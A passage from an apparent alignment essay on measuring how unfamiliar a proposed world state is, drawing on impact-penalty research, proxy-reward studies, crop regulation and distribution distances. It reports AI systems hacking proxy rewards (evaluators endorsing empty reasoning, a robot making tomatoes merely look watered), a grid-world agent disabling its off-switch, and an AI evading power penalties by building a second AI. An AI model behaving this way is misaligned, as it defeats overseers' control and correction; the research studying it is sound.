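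*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics, rewarding it when such a group of four evaluators thought its answers were correct. Accuracy rose at first. With more training, accuracy fell while the average score the evaluators gave kept rising, because the model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of them endorsed. In the version with a single evaluator, giving that evaluator the correct answers to 1 per cent of the questions largely prevented this.

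That result is encouraging for mathematics, where correct answers are available. The equivalent for world states would be reliable human judgements of a few of the states in question. People can give these for familiar states, but not with much confidence for unfamiliar ones.

### When the concepts themselves come apart

Steiner borrows the term "model splintering" from Stuart Armstrong, whose account focuses more on the concepts people use to state their values. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong says that splintering happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. Temperature is a mild case, since the word first described how hot or cold things feel, and the concept has since split into one used in physics and another used in the study of sensation.

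In Armstrong's main example, every picture of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, every picture of an unsmiling face has the word "sad", and an AI gets a reward for the "happy" pictures. As long as the word and the expression match, it makes no difference which of them the reward depends on. Then the AI learns to change the words and labels an unsmiling face "happy". People now have to decide for the first time whether they wanted the word or the smile.

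This is combination novelty, since unsmiling faces and the word "happy" are both common in the record but never occur together. A measure that included both facial expression and the word could detect the new picture, but if the word were the only feature, the new picture would be at a distance of zero from the familiar ones. King and Zeng's inequality doesn't apply in that case, because a value model that depends on the smile isn't a function of the listed features.

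Even simple data contain a great many features, so a longer list isn't a complete answer. Armstrong describes pictures with one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a program could sort the pictures just as well by any of hundreds of small curves. The features worth distinguishing depend on the new pictures. The program needs to separate top from bottom if some have a zero above a one, and left from right if some have digits made from mismatched halves.

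A feature list that suits the past may be too coarse for a particular future, but adding features to fit that future conflicts with King and Zeng's advice to choose the variables before checking a case. Their advice prevents analysts from adding features until a state looks strange. One compromise would be to decide in advance that a feature will be added if two value models that agree on the whole record would rate the proposed future differently because of it. Armstrong's group has published a test of a related skill, in which a program detects that features no longer occur together and proposes several interpretations of what the reward might have meant. People could then choose between them, if they can tell which one they want.

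### Two ways to weight by relevance

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, devised a relevance-weighted measure for maps, such as vegetation maps, that machine learning produces from scattered measurements. They define a model's "area of applicability" as the places where it should perform about as well as it did in tests. Their method expresses each feature in standard deviations and multiplies it by how much the trained model relies on that feature. It then measures the distance in these weighted features from a new place to the nearest training record, and divides this by the average distance between training records.

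Suppose a value model gives income a weight of 0.6, life expectancy a weight of 0.4 and the length of street names no weight. A proposed country differs from the nearest record by 0.5 standard deviations in income, 1 in life expectancy and 5 in street-name length. The ordinary distance is √(0.25 + 1 + 25), or about 5.1, nearly all of it due to the street names. The weighted distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If records are on average 1 apart on the weighted scale, the country is closer to its nearest record than records typically are to each other.

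The threshold also comes from the model's tests. Meyer and Pebesma divide the training records into groups and measure how far each record is from the nearest one in another group. After removing outliers, they use the largest of these distances as the threshold. This suits Steiner's purpose better than a round number of standard deviations, because it reflects the distances over which someone has tested the model. But a model can't learn to rely on a feature that never varied in its training data, so the presence of cancer would get no weight.

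*A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) measures the divergence between two collections of cases using a chosen class of yes-or-no judgements. For world states, the collections might be past societies and possible futures, and the class might contain every reasonable way of deciding whether a society is acceptable. Any two judgements in the class disagree about some proportion of each collection. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two proportions across all pairs of judgements. If one pair disagrees about 2 per cent of past societies and 60 per cent of possible futures, and no other pair has a larger difference, the divergence is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16. Features that no judgement in the class depends on do not affect the divergence.

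Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for any judgement in the class,

error on the futures ≤ error on the record + half the divergence + λ,

where λ is the lowest combined error that any single judgement in the class achieves on the two collections. λ is small if one way of judging works for both. If the right values change with the surroundings, as the reader who mentioned apples and Doritos suggested to Steiner, λ may be large, and the theorem then guarantees very little even if the divergence is zero.

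The result also depends on how broad the class of judgements is. If the class contains every possible judgement, it includes two judgements that agree about every past society and disagree about every new one, so any collection of new futures is at the maximum distance from the record. As with the ugly duckling theorem, someone has to exclude most of the possible judgements.

### Whether relevance assumes the answer

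One objection is that this approach is circular. The measure is supposed to protect people from an AI that has misunderstood their values, but its relevance weights come from a model of those values, so the measure would fail where the model is wrong. If the model leaves out privacy, privacy gets no weight, and a world without privacy may look familiar. Measuring disagreement among a group of models doesn't avoid this if they all leave out privacy.

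Leaving values out doesn't seem to work either. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has developed measures of an AI's impact, says in an interview with AXRP that a measure independent of human values probably can't be useful, a point she credits to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. She retells an example from Stuart Armstrong, whose post *Reversible changes* (2019) is subtitled "consider a bucket of water". A robot crossing a room might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, probably nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the spill could matter a great deal. The robot needs to know something about what people want from the water to tell whether the spill is a large effect.

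Krakovna and Shah discuss impact, but the argument also applies to familiarity. The pool after the spill has either thousands of precedents or none, depending on whether the contents of the bucket count as a feature.

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong replies that rough knowledge of human preferences may be enough. People of every political and moral outlook would agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and that how it stirs the air doesn't matter. They can agree on this while disagreeing about what a good society looks like, so a list of what matters should be easier to write than a full account of human values. Krakovna also thinks that preferences could enter a measure through its features or its weights. A separate penalty based on those preferences might be easier to inspect than one large model of everything people want.

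King and Zeng's bound partly supports Armstrong's reply, because its rates depend on how strongly a judgement responds to a feature, not on whether the response is favourable. Someone who thinks large differences in income are unjust and someone who thinks they are a fair reward for effort could both give income inequality a high weight. They could therefore agree on how far a state is from the record even if they disagree about whether to go there.

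But rough knowledge is least reliable for features that have never varied. People know that vases matter because they have seen broken ones, but nobody has seen a society in which, say, everyone can read everyone else's thoughts. When it's unclear whether a feature matters, including it seems safer. Leaving out a feature that matters can make a dangerous state look familiar. Including an irrelevant one makes a harmless state look strange, but people can correct that mistake by looking at which feature caused it. They can't do this for thousands of features at once, so the list still has to be fairly short.

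## Judging the end state or the technology used to reach it

A list of features based on what people care about can easily leave out how a state came about. For example, health workers might eliminate malaria from a country with drugs, bed nets and insecticides, as they have in dozens of countries. Alternatively, an AI might release microscopic machines that copy themselves, enter people's blood and destroy the parasite. If the features are death rates, incomes and life expectancy, both versions end in the same state. If the features include the actions and technologies that led there, the two versions differ, because only the first has precedents.

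A familiar technology can also lead to an unfamiliar state. Doctors had been vaccinating people against smallpox for nearly two centuries by the time the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but a world without smallpox had no precedent in modern records.

### Reasons to look at each

People mostly want a particular end state, not the technology that produces it. Someone who no longer gets malaria has little reason to care whether a pill or a machine is responsible. A strict rule against unfamiliar technology would also have blocked vaccination in 1796 and every new drug since. How familiar a technology seems also depends on which features we use to describe it, as it does for end states. A new malaria treatment is familiar if described as a pill but unfamiliar if described by its molecule.

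Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to consider how a plan would achieve them, because the results are only a forecast until somebody acts. Decades of use support the forecast for bed nets, but the forecast for the machines comes from a model of something nobody has tried. The predicted end state might be entirely familiar, with malaria gone and everything else as before, and the prediction might still deserve very little trust. Answers far from the data depend heavily on the choice of model, as King and Zeng showed for historical what-if questions. I think this is a decisive reason not to judge a plan only by its predicted end state.

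Some people would also object to certain ways of reaching an end state, whatever that state is like. If the AI had tested its machines on people without asking them, many would think worse of the result even if the tests had harmed nobody.

### Whether a complete end state includes the route

One reply is that the two routes lead to end states with different features. After the last parasite dies, the machines are still in people's blood, and the factory, the designs and the knowledge of how to make more still exist. A full enough description of the end state would include all of these, and it would differ greatly from a description of the country that used drugs. On this view, we need a longer list of features rather than a separate measure of routes.

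Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, has a similar example. An AI could paint all the world's cars pink with ordinary paint or with self-copying nanomachines. If the nanomachines keep copying themselves after the last car is pink, the two resulting worlds differ in much more than how the cars were painted. Naiff and Goel discuss a more extreme case, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Two strawberries on a plate are a very familiar end state, but a machine that can arrange living cells that precisely could presumably do much more.

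The reply works for technologies that stay in the world, though the result depends on when the state is measured. If the machines lie dormant for twenty years and then start to spread, a description of the country after one year has to include what they could do as well as what they have done. Ordinary statistics don't show what a technology could do, since a country that builds nuclear weapons and never uses them can have the same death rates and incomes as before.

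The reply is weaker for technologies that leave nothing behind, where it can still succeed but only by changing what "end state" means. Suppose the AI removes every machine afterwards, but there was a 1 in 100 chance that the machines would escape control and kill millions of people. In the other 99 cases, the end state is the same as with drugs. One can still detect the danger by comparing the probabilities of all the possible end states before anyone acts, but this compares gambles rather than two finished worlds. If people object to how the AI tested the machines, the reply can include their objection only by counting the country's history as one of its features. The end state is then no longer separate from the route used to reach it.

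### Capabilities as features

If what a technology makes possible belongs in the description, someone has to measure it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a way to do this for an AI's own abilities. They give the AI its task and also a set of extra goals, which it never has to pursue. Each goal supplies one feature of the situation, namely the score the AI could get if it pursued that goal from then on. The penalty for an action is

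the sum over all extra goals of |attainable score after the action − attainable score after doing nothing|.

They then divide the penalty by the total attainable score after doing nothing, multiply it by a weight λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

In an invented example with three extra goals, the AI could score 50, 40 and 10 on them by doing nothing. Distributing malaria drugs changes the scores to 50, 42 and 10, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02. Building the machines changes them to 50, 45 and 90, because the machines are very useful for the third goal, so the penalty is 85 ÷ 100 = 0.85. If ending malaria earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is multiplied by λ = 0.67, the drugs score about 0.99 and the machines about 0.43. The AI therefore prefers the drugs, even though the health outcomes are equal.

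The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an AI that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling its off-switch.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. In each, the AI earned a reward of 1 for completing a task. If it caused a particular side effect, they subtracted 2 from its final score without telling the AI. The side effects included pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could move it, bumping into a person and disabling the off-switch. An ordinary learning program got the best outcome in only two of the five worlds, while the full version of the new method did so in all five. A version that penalized only losses of ability disabled the off-switch. The method used 30 random extra goals by default, but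 five were enough. The researchers take the success of random goals as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is connected with the ability to achieve many others.

A simpler version failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for a single step, after which the AI could still disable the switch. With the settings used, the difference was 1 before scaling, whereas comparing it with an actual shutdown would have given 250. The full version looked nine steps ahead. An AI that judged a technology by its effect on abilities next year could similarly miss powers that take twenty years to develop.

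Naiff and Goel later pointed out that these penalties concern only what the AI itself can do, so an AI that must not gain power could build a second, independent AI and let that one gain power instead. The same limitation affects the malaria example. An AI that could build the machines whenever it liked gains little ability by building them today, but the people who can now get hold of them may gain a lot. A penalty meant to capture what a technology makes possible would have to count everyone's abilities.

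*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the attainable scores with ratings from any collection of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The system makes the penalty heavier after a violation and lighter after safe actions. In tests on programming tasks and games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target. Using overseers' ratings makes the idea easier to apply to current AI systems, but the ratings no longer have to measure capabilities.

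Turner and colleagues' penalty measures impact, whereas a measure of familiarity would compare what people in a proposed world could do with what people in past societies could do. A country where any hospital can rewrite a living person's genes would then fall outside the historical record even if its death rates were ordinary. Nobody seems to have drawn up a list of such abilities, and as with any other list, it would be hard to decide which items to include and how many.

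### Comparing one success with another

A penalty on impact or unfamiliarity has to exempt the result people asked for, such as the end of malaria. Arbital considers exempting everything that follows from completing the task, but that would also exempt the further spread of any self-copying machines used for the task. Exempting only the good consequences would require the AI to know which ones are good, and an impact penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

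Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the AI's success with the same success in a world where the AI was off. Their example is an AI that gives investment advice. If the owner's fortune has grown tenfold after a year, the owner announces that the advice was good. If the AI fails to switch on, something else sends the advice, perhaps a person, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet, and it might happen to be lucky. The impact is then

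R = the largest value of |P(cell | AI on, success announced) − P(cell | AI off, success announced)| over all cells,

where the cells are the same groups of similar worlds as in their original formula. Being rich adds nothing to the impact because the owner is rich on both sides of the comparison. Taking over the stock exchange does add to it, because people who get rich through lucky advice don't usually take over the stock exchange.

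Without the AI, successes against malaria would mostly involve drugs, nets and vaccines. An AI that ran a good campaign with these tools would produce a similar world. If it used self-copying machines, their presence would set its world apart, and that difference would count against it. The comparison can therefore discourage strange technologies without anyone having to list them, if they leave traces in the features that define the cells.

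The method depends on success being reasonably likely without the AI. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks and succeeds if that stock does better than all the others. A random choice would succeed once in 1,000 times, and nothing odd needs to happen for that. They call such an AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely what people might have achieved by luck.

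The comparison fails if success without the AI is almost impossible. Suppose that, with the AI off, people have a 10 per cent chance of ending the disease by the deadline, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that officials announce its end by mistake or fraud. About 99 per cent of the worlds with an announcement are then free of the disease, and the comparison is sensible. If the chance of ending the disease is one in a million instead, only about 0.1 per cent of the worlds with an announcement are free of it. The AI could then keep its measured impact low by arranging a false announcement and doing nothing about the disease.

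Even an announcement that is never wrong would not entirely fix this, because worlds where a nearly impossible event happens tend to be strange in other ways. For example, a government might have forced every scientist to work on the disease, or someone might have built a different, less cautious AI. A world that resembles these is not necessarily safe or familiar. The method is therefore most useful for achieving sooner what people would probably have achieved anyway, and least useful for the achievements that most need a powerful AI.

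Armstrong and Levinstein have another idea for hard cases, which they illustrate with a laser that must hit an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical aim, and each cares only about worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give its answer without expecting to change anything. Since both are in fact on, their combined answers aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. This works only as long as neither AI finds out that the other is on. That may be feasible for two programs that each output a number, but it is hard to see how it would work for a medical campaign in which both had to act in the world.

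Even where success is likely, typical success is a questionable standard. Arbital discusses a related rule that would allow any consequence shared by most ways of completing a task. Its objection is that we would want an AI shutting down a nuclear power station to release less radiation than usual. Similarly, a penalty on every difference from ordinary success would penalize a malaria campaign for having unusually few side effects.

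### Keeping actions or states close

The methods so far have little experimental support beyond tiny grid worlds. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide better evidence on a closely related choice. They start with a trusted policy, an established way of choosing actions, such as a model of how people usually drive. They then train an AI to improve a score that is only a stand-in for the true goal, and compare two ways of restraining it. One keeps the AI's actions in each situation close to those of the trusted policy. The other keeps the overall mix of situations the AI gets into close to the trusted policy's mix, either counting the actions it takes there or ignoring them.

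In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the true score depends on the patient's health, but the stand-in score prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the trusted policy takes similar actions, yet over time the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

If the trusted policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a safe condition at each step, the probability that it is still there after 100 steps is about 37 per cent. If another policy has a 2 per cent chance, the probability is about 13 per cent. The two policies choose almost the same actions almost all the time, but after a while they are usually in different places. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, within a very broad family of penalties on differences in action, none can guarantee an improvement. For each penalty, there is some environment where a policy does better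 on the penalized score and worse on the true one.

They do prove a guarantee for the mix of situations and actions. It requires the stand-in to have a positive correlation r with the true score in the situations where the trusted policy operates. Then

gain in true score ≥ (1/r) × (gain in stand-in score − √((1 − r²) × D)),

where both gains are relative to the trusted policy and in standard deviations under it, and D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new mix is from the old one. In words, an improvement in the stand-in is a real improvement if it is large enough compared with how far the AI has moved from familiar situations. The weaker the correlation, the less the AI can move.

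Suppose the trusted policy spends 99 per cent of its time in ordinary conditions and 1 per cent in unusual ones, and the new policy raises the unusual share to 10 per cent. D is about 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 0.8 in the stand-in guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.3. If the trusted policy had spent only 0.01 per cent of its time in the unusual conditions, D would be about 100, and the stand-in would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain. If the trusted policy was never in those conditions, the theorem wouldn't apply.

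Machines that destroy malaria parasites would put the world in conditions that no trusted policy has ever produced. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can't support an improvement that requires entering such a state. This seems right for a guarantee based on the record of trusted policies, though it couldn't have supported the first vaccine either.

They tested both kinds of restraint on five tasks. In the traffic simulation, the stand-in is average speed, and an unrestrained AI raises it by blocking motorway slip roads so that cars already on the motorway can go faster. In the pandemic simulation, the stand-in leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot can water tomatoes or stand where all the tomatoes merely look watered. The table gives median true scores over five runs for the diabetes simulation and these three, with the chi-squared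 penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Task | Trusted policy | No restraint | Similar actions | Similar situations | Similar situations and actions | Trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
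| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Keeping both situations and actions similar worked better than keeping only actions similar in all four tasks. In the diabetes task, it achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true score, while keeping only actions similar achieved none. But in the pandemic task, even the best restraint achieved only about 16 per cent. The remaining task was training a chatbot, with a small reward model standing in for a larger one. The two kinds of restraint are equivalent there because each conversation consists of one question and one answer. The chi-squared penalty raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the penalty developers usually apply.

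Laidlaw and colleagues compare all the situations the AI passes through, not just the last one, so their results don't support judging the end state alone. An AI that took a strange route would be in strange situations along the way. Ignoring actions worked best in the pandemic task but hardly improved on the trusted policy in traffic, where requiring similar actions did much better. The experiments support monitoring the conditions a plan creates from start to finish, and sometimes the actions as well.

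Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the restraint by looking at the true score, which nobody would have in practice. They also found that policies trained with the original method still entered some situations that the trusted policy never had. The restraint relies on a program that estimates how unusual a situation is, and this program had received too little training. More training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and diabetes tasks the program detected no such situations, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

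Their own method is designed for the worst true score consistent with the correlation, and it gave better worst-case results than the original. One version assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when that assumption held, but did worse when the true score depended on features absent from training. The version without that assumption looks safer for world states, because nobody has a complete list of their features.

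*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) argues that staying near any trusted policy makes it hard to stop bad behaviour without also preventing real improvement. When the paper's AI has a surprising experience, it forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from it. It compares the two forecasts using its current estimate of what is valuable, rather than measuring distance, and discards the experience if learning from it would make things worse by that estimate.

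In one test, the AI has to move a box upwards, and a new button gives it 5 extra points. The AI rejected the experience when pressing the button led it to push the box the wrong way, and accepted it when the button did no harm. A measure of distance alone would have given similar results for the new button in both cases. The method did about as well as training on the true score in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. However, it needs examples of harmless behaviour to start from, and its guarantee holds only if its estimate of value is accurate. Steiner thinks nobody should assume such accuracy in very unfamiliar worlds.

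### What crop and food law does

For decades, regulators of new crops have had to choose between judging the plant and judging the method used to produce it. Canada mainly judges the plant. Breeders need approval to release a plant with a novel trait, roughly one that is new to the species as grown in Canada and could affect the environment. The rule applies whether they used crossing, mutation or genetic engineering. Canadian guidance also uses a concept of "familiarity", which covers knowledge of a plant species and experience of growing it in the country.

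The EU looks first at the technique used to make an organism. Its 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms requires approval for organisms whose genes people have altered in ways that don't occur in nature, but exempts some older methods, including the use of chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record, so gene-edited crops needed approval.

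Clearfield canola shows how the tests can disagree. Its developers exposed canola cells to a chemical that causes mutations, then selected plants that could survive a particular group of herbicides. Canada assessed it in 1995 as a plant with a novel trait, but the EU directive exempts it because breeders had been causing mutations with chemicals for decades. A gene-edited crop can get the opposite result if its trait is already common in the species.

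| Crop | Canada's test of the trait | The EU's 2001 test of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant canola from chemical mutation | Novel | Exempt |
| Gene-edited crop with a trait already common in the species | Not novel | Needs approval |

Each test has an obvious weakness. Canada's test can miss an unexpected effect of a new technique if nobody lists the effect as a trait. The EU's test can treat two genetically identical plants differently because breeders made them in different ways.

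The EU has since moved towards considering both a plant's traits and the technique used to produce it. In December 2025, negotiators for its member states and Parliament reached a provisional deal on what EU law calls new genomic techniques. Under the deal, edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding are treated largely like conventional ones. Other edited plants, and any that tolerate herbicides, stay under the stricter rules.

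EU food law makes the reference set unusually explicit. A food can count as novel only if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, when the first EU rules on novel foods took effect. Chia seeds needed approval on these grounds, although people in Central America had eaten them for centuries. The date is fixed, so a food that Europeans first ate in 1998 is still legally novel however many of them eat it now. A measure for world states would need a better way to add conditions to the reference set as they become familiar.

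Under the same law, a new production process makes a food novel if it significantly changes the food's composition or structure in a way that affects its nutritional value, how the body processes it or the level of undesirable substances in it. The process therefore matters when it changes the product in these ways, which fits the argument that routes are features of the end state. This test is probably enough for deciding whether a loaf of bread is safe to eat, but it wouldn't be enough for the machines that end malaria, because an inspector who examined only the cured patients wouldn't learn what else the machines could do.

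## World totals, distributions and individual lives

A world state has no obvious unit of comparison. One can compare the whole world with its own past, each country with other countries, or each person with other people, and the same future can look unprecedented in one comparison and ordinary in another. People usually describe large units by totals and averages, which can stay the same while nearly everyone's life changes.

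### What a total leaves out

Ten people have 10 units of income each. Later, one of them has 91 and the other nine have 1 each. Total income is still 100 and the mean is still 10, so the distance between the two states is zero if average income is the only feature measured.

The Wasserstein distance, which takes its name from the mathematician Leonid Vaserstein, compares whole distributions. For incomes, one lines up each population from poorest to richest, finds the gap between the two incomes at each place in the line, and averages the gaps:

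W = (1/n) × the sum over all n places of |new income at place i − old income at place i|.

Nine places have a gap of 9 and one has a gap of 81, so W, the average amount by which incomes moved, is (81 + 81) ÷ 10 = 16.2. It exceeds the mean income because the same 81 units count once as losses and once as a gain.

The Wasserstein distance between two income distributions can also miss changes, because it doesn't depend on which family has which income. If a revolution made every rich family swap incomes with a poor one, the distance would be zero, although hardly anyone would be living as before.

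### Measures that disagree about the poorest tenth

In another invented case, the poorest 10 per cent of people go from $2 to $3 a day and nobody else's income changes. The poverty line is $2.50, and no earlier society had a poverty rate of zero.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in mean income | 10 cents |
| Wasserstein distance | 10 cents |
| Poverty rate | Falls from 10% to 0%, a value never recorded |
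| Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new shares from the old | 0.105 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of the old shares from the new | Infinite |

The first two results are equal because nobody lost income. When all the changes go in one direction, the Wasserstein distance equals the size of the change in the mean.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures how surprising one distribution would be to someone who expected another. It works on the shares of people in each category, here below and above the poverty line. If P is the distribution that occurs and Q is the one expected, the divergence is

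the sum over all categories of p × ln(p ÷ q),

where p and q are the category's shares in P and Q. Someone who expected the old shares and found the new ones would see everyone above the line instead of 90 per cent, which gives 1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.105. Someone who expected the new shares and found the old ones would meet poor people after giving them a probability of zero. That adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0), which is infinite.

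The divergence is finite in one direction because the old world already had every category of people found in the new one, and infinite in the other because one of the old categories has disappeared. For a rule about staying in familiar conditions, the finite direction seems more relevant, because people already know what life above the line is like. An AI that used the other direction would treat the last step out of poverty as an infinite departure. In a world of 8 billion with one poor person left, the divergence of the old shares from the new would be only about 2.0, but would become infinite when that person's income rose above $2.50.

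The result also depends on where the line is. With a line at $4, 10 per cent of people are below it before and after, so the divergence is zero in both directions. With the line at $2.50, raising the poorest to $300 a day would give the same two results as raising them to $3. The Wasserstein distance doesn't need a line and is greater for the larger raise, but it depends on the scale used for income. In dollars, raising the poorest to $3 and giving everyone 10 cents both produce a distance of 10 cents. Using logarithms of income, and assuming the other 90 per cent earn $50 a day, the first change is about six times as large as the second. That seems closer to how much the two policies would change people's lives.

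### One world, two hundred countries, billions of people

The world as a whole has only one history, with one entry per year. Because many features follow a trend, most years are new in some respect. Countries provide about two hundred histories, and individual people provide billions.

A world in which every adult can read would be unprecedented, although some countries already come close. Life as a literate adult would still be familiar, since billions of people have lived it. A world state can therefore be unprecedented even if every life in it is of a familiar kind.

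This happens partly because averages vary less than the things they average. If individual incomes range from $1 to $1,000 a day and national averages from $2 to $150, a country with an average of $200 is outside the record for countries, but everyone in it could have an income that thousands of people have had before. The same effect appears in maps. *Spatial scale affects novel and disappeared climate change projections in Alaska* compares the climates of the last ice age with modern ones, and on its detailed maps, 55.9 per cent of Alaska had a climate that no longer exists in the state. Coarser maps generally show a larger share of land with novel or vanished climates, because averaging over larger areas removes extremes that could have provided a match.

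More records also allow a longer list of features, but not by much. Going from 15,000 country-years to 8 billion people raises the number of features usable with the convex hull only from about 12 to about 30, according to the formula for a cube. The real gain is probably smaller, because people in the same country and period share much of their surroundings.

World averages can look ordinary even when a few lives are unlike any before. If a clinic kept ten people alive to 300 who would otherwise have died at 80, in a world of 8 billion, mean lifespan would rise by about nine seconds. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of lifespan would also be about nine seconds. But the longest well-documented human life lasted 122 years, so each patient's lifespan would be 178 years from the nearest precedent.

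Comparing individual lives still leaves billions of distances to summarize. Averaging them would hide the ten patients again. The largest distance would reveal them, but it would also make a whole world look strange because of one eccentric person. Reporting the largest distance together with the share of lives beyond the threshold would help overseers tell whether the strangeness is limited to one clinic or spread across a civilization.

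### How far to look for a precedent

Even after the unit is chosen, the result depends on where one looks for precedents. Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach (2007) tested this with climates in *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD*. For each patch of land, they took the summer and winter temperatures and precipitation projected for the end of this century, then searched for the most similar climate of the late twentieth century.

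Scientific American's *100-Year Forecast* reports the results of one search, which looked anywhere on Earth's land for present climates that match future ones. If emissions kept growing unchecked, 12 to 39 per cent of land would have a climate that currently exists nowhere. With slower growth in emissions, the share would be 4 to 20 per cent.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Climate-Dissimilarity Dataset* contains a second search, limited to matches within 500 km. Ecologists use such limits because plants and animals can spread only so far, as Yegorova, Dobrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spatial climate analogs in climate change research, impact assessment, and decision-making*. The global search already includes every match within 500 km, so the limit can never produce a closer climate match. With the same threshold, the novel share under unchecked emissions must therefore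 be at least the 12 to 39 per cent found in the global search.

Jackson told Scientific American that if Memphis's climate moved to Chicago, people could look at Memphis to see what Chicago would become. The two cities are nearly 800 km apart. Chicago's new climate would therefore be familiar in the global search but novel in the 500 km search, unless a place within 500 km also matched.

Political or geographical borders can have the same effect as a distance limit. Yegorova and colleagues define a climate as having no match relative to a chosen search area, which may be a province, a continent or the whole Earth. In *Contemporary climatic analogs for 540 North American urban areas*, most cities on the western and south-eastern coasts have no good match for their future climate, even under moderate emissions. The study suggests that this is partly due to the range of climates in its search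 area.

A larger reference set can remove most of the novelty. In *Pliocene and Eocene provide best analogs for near-future climates*, Burke, Williams and colleagues (2018) added simulated climates from as long as 50 million years ago. With these included, only 2.1 per cent of land had a novel climate by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario, and 8.7 per cent by 2280. They attribute the difference from earlier studies to the larger reference set. The comparison with the earlier estimate of 12 to 39 per cent isn't exact, because the 2018 study also used different climate models, emissions scenarios and distance rules.

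Whether those ancient climates should count depends on the measure's purpose. Every living species has ancestors that survived them, which is some evidence that life can adapt. But no human has lived in the climate of 50 million years ago, and Burke and colleagues say the Earth is heading for a climate unlike any farming societies have known. A measure meant to show where human judgement becomes unreliable should include only conditions that people have experienced and recorded some judgement of. By that standard, a medieval peasant's life is a weak precedent, since few peasants wrote down what they thought of it. Yegorova and colleagues say climate planners sometimes apply a similar test by searching only among places their audience knows.

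Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach also searched in reverse, from each present climate to the most similar future one. Under unchecked emissions, 10 to 48 per cent of land has a climate that would no longer exist anywhere by 2100. This corresponds to the infinite Kullback-Leibler result, in which something in the old world has no counterpart in the new one. A search for novel conditions alone wouldn't detect these disappearing climates.

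Searching for the nearest match can also miss a loss of variety, because many new cases can share one precedent. Burke and colleagues counted how many different past climates were the closest match for somewhere on Earth. In their projections for 2280 under high emissions, that number fell by 29 to 41 per cent, depending on the climate model, as more places matched the same few climates at the edge of the record.

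In an extreme case, an AI could give everyone the life of one contented librarian in Aarhus. Each life would have an exact precedent, so the distance to the nearest match would be zero for all 8 billion people. The Wasserstein distance from today's population would be large, because each past life can serve as a match only as often as it occurred. A measure based on individual lives therefore needs the nearest-match distance to find new kinds of life and the Wasserstein distance to find large changes in how common the old kinds are.

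### Whether the same people are poor, ill and unschooled

A measure that includes the full distribution of every feature can still miss how the features are combined in individual lives. For example, two societies of ten people might each have three people who are poor, three who are ill and three who have had no schooling. In one society, the same three people have all three problems, while in the other, nine people have one problem each.

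| | Same three people | Nine different people |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each problem | 30% | 30% |
| People with at least one problem | 30% | 90% |
| People with all three | 30% | 0% |
| Alkire-Foster score, counting people with at least one problem | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Alkire-Foster score, counting people with at least two | 0.30 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance between the two societies is zero when measured separately for each problem. It can also be measured over whole people, where the distance between two people is the number of problems that only one of them has. Turning the first society into the second then takes at least 12 changes. Six of the seven healthy, schooled and well-off people gain one problem each, the seventh stays the same, and the three worst-off people lose two problems each. Averaged over the ten people, the distance is 1.2 out of a possible 3.

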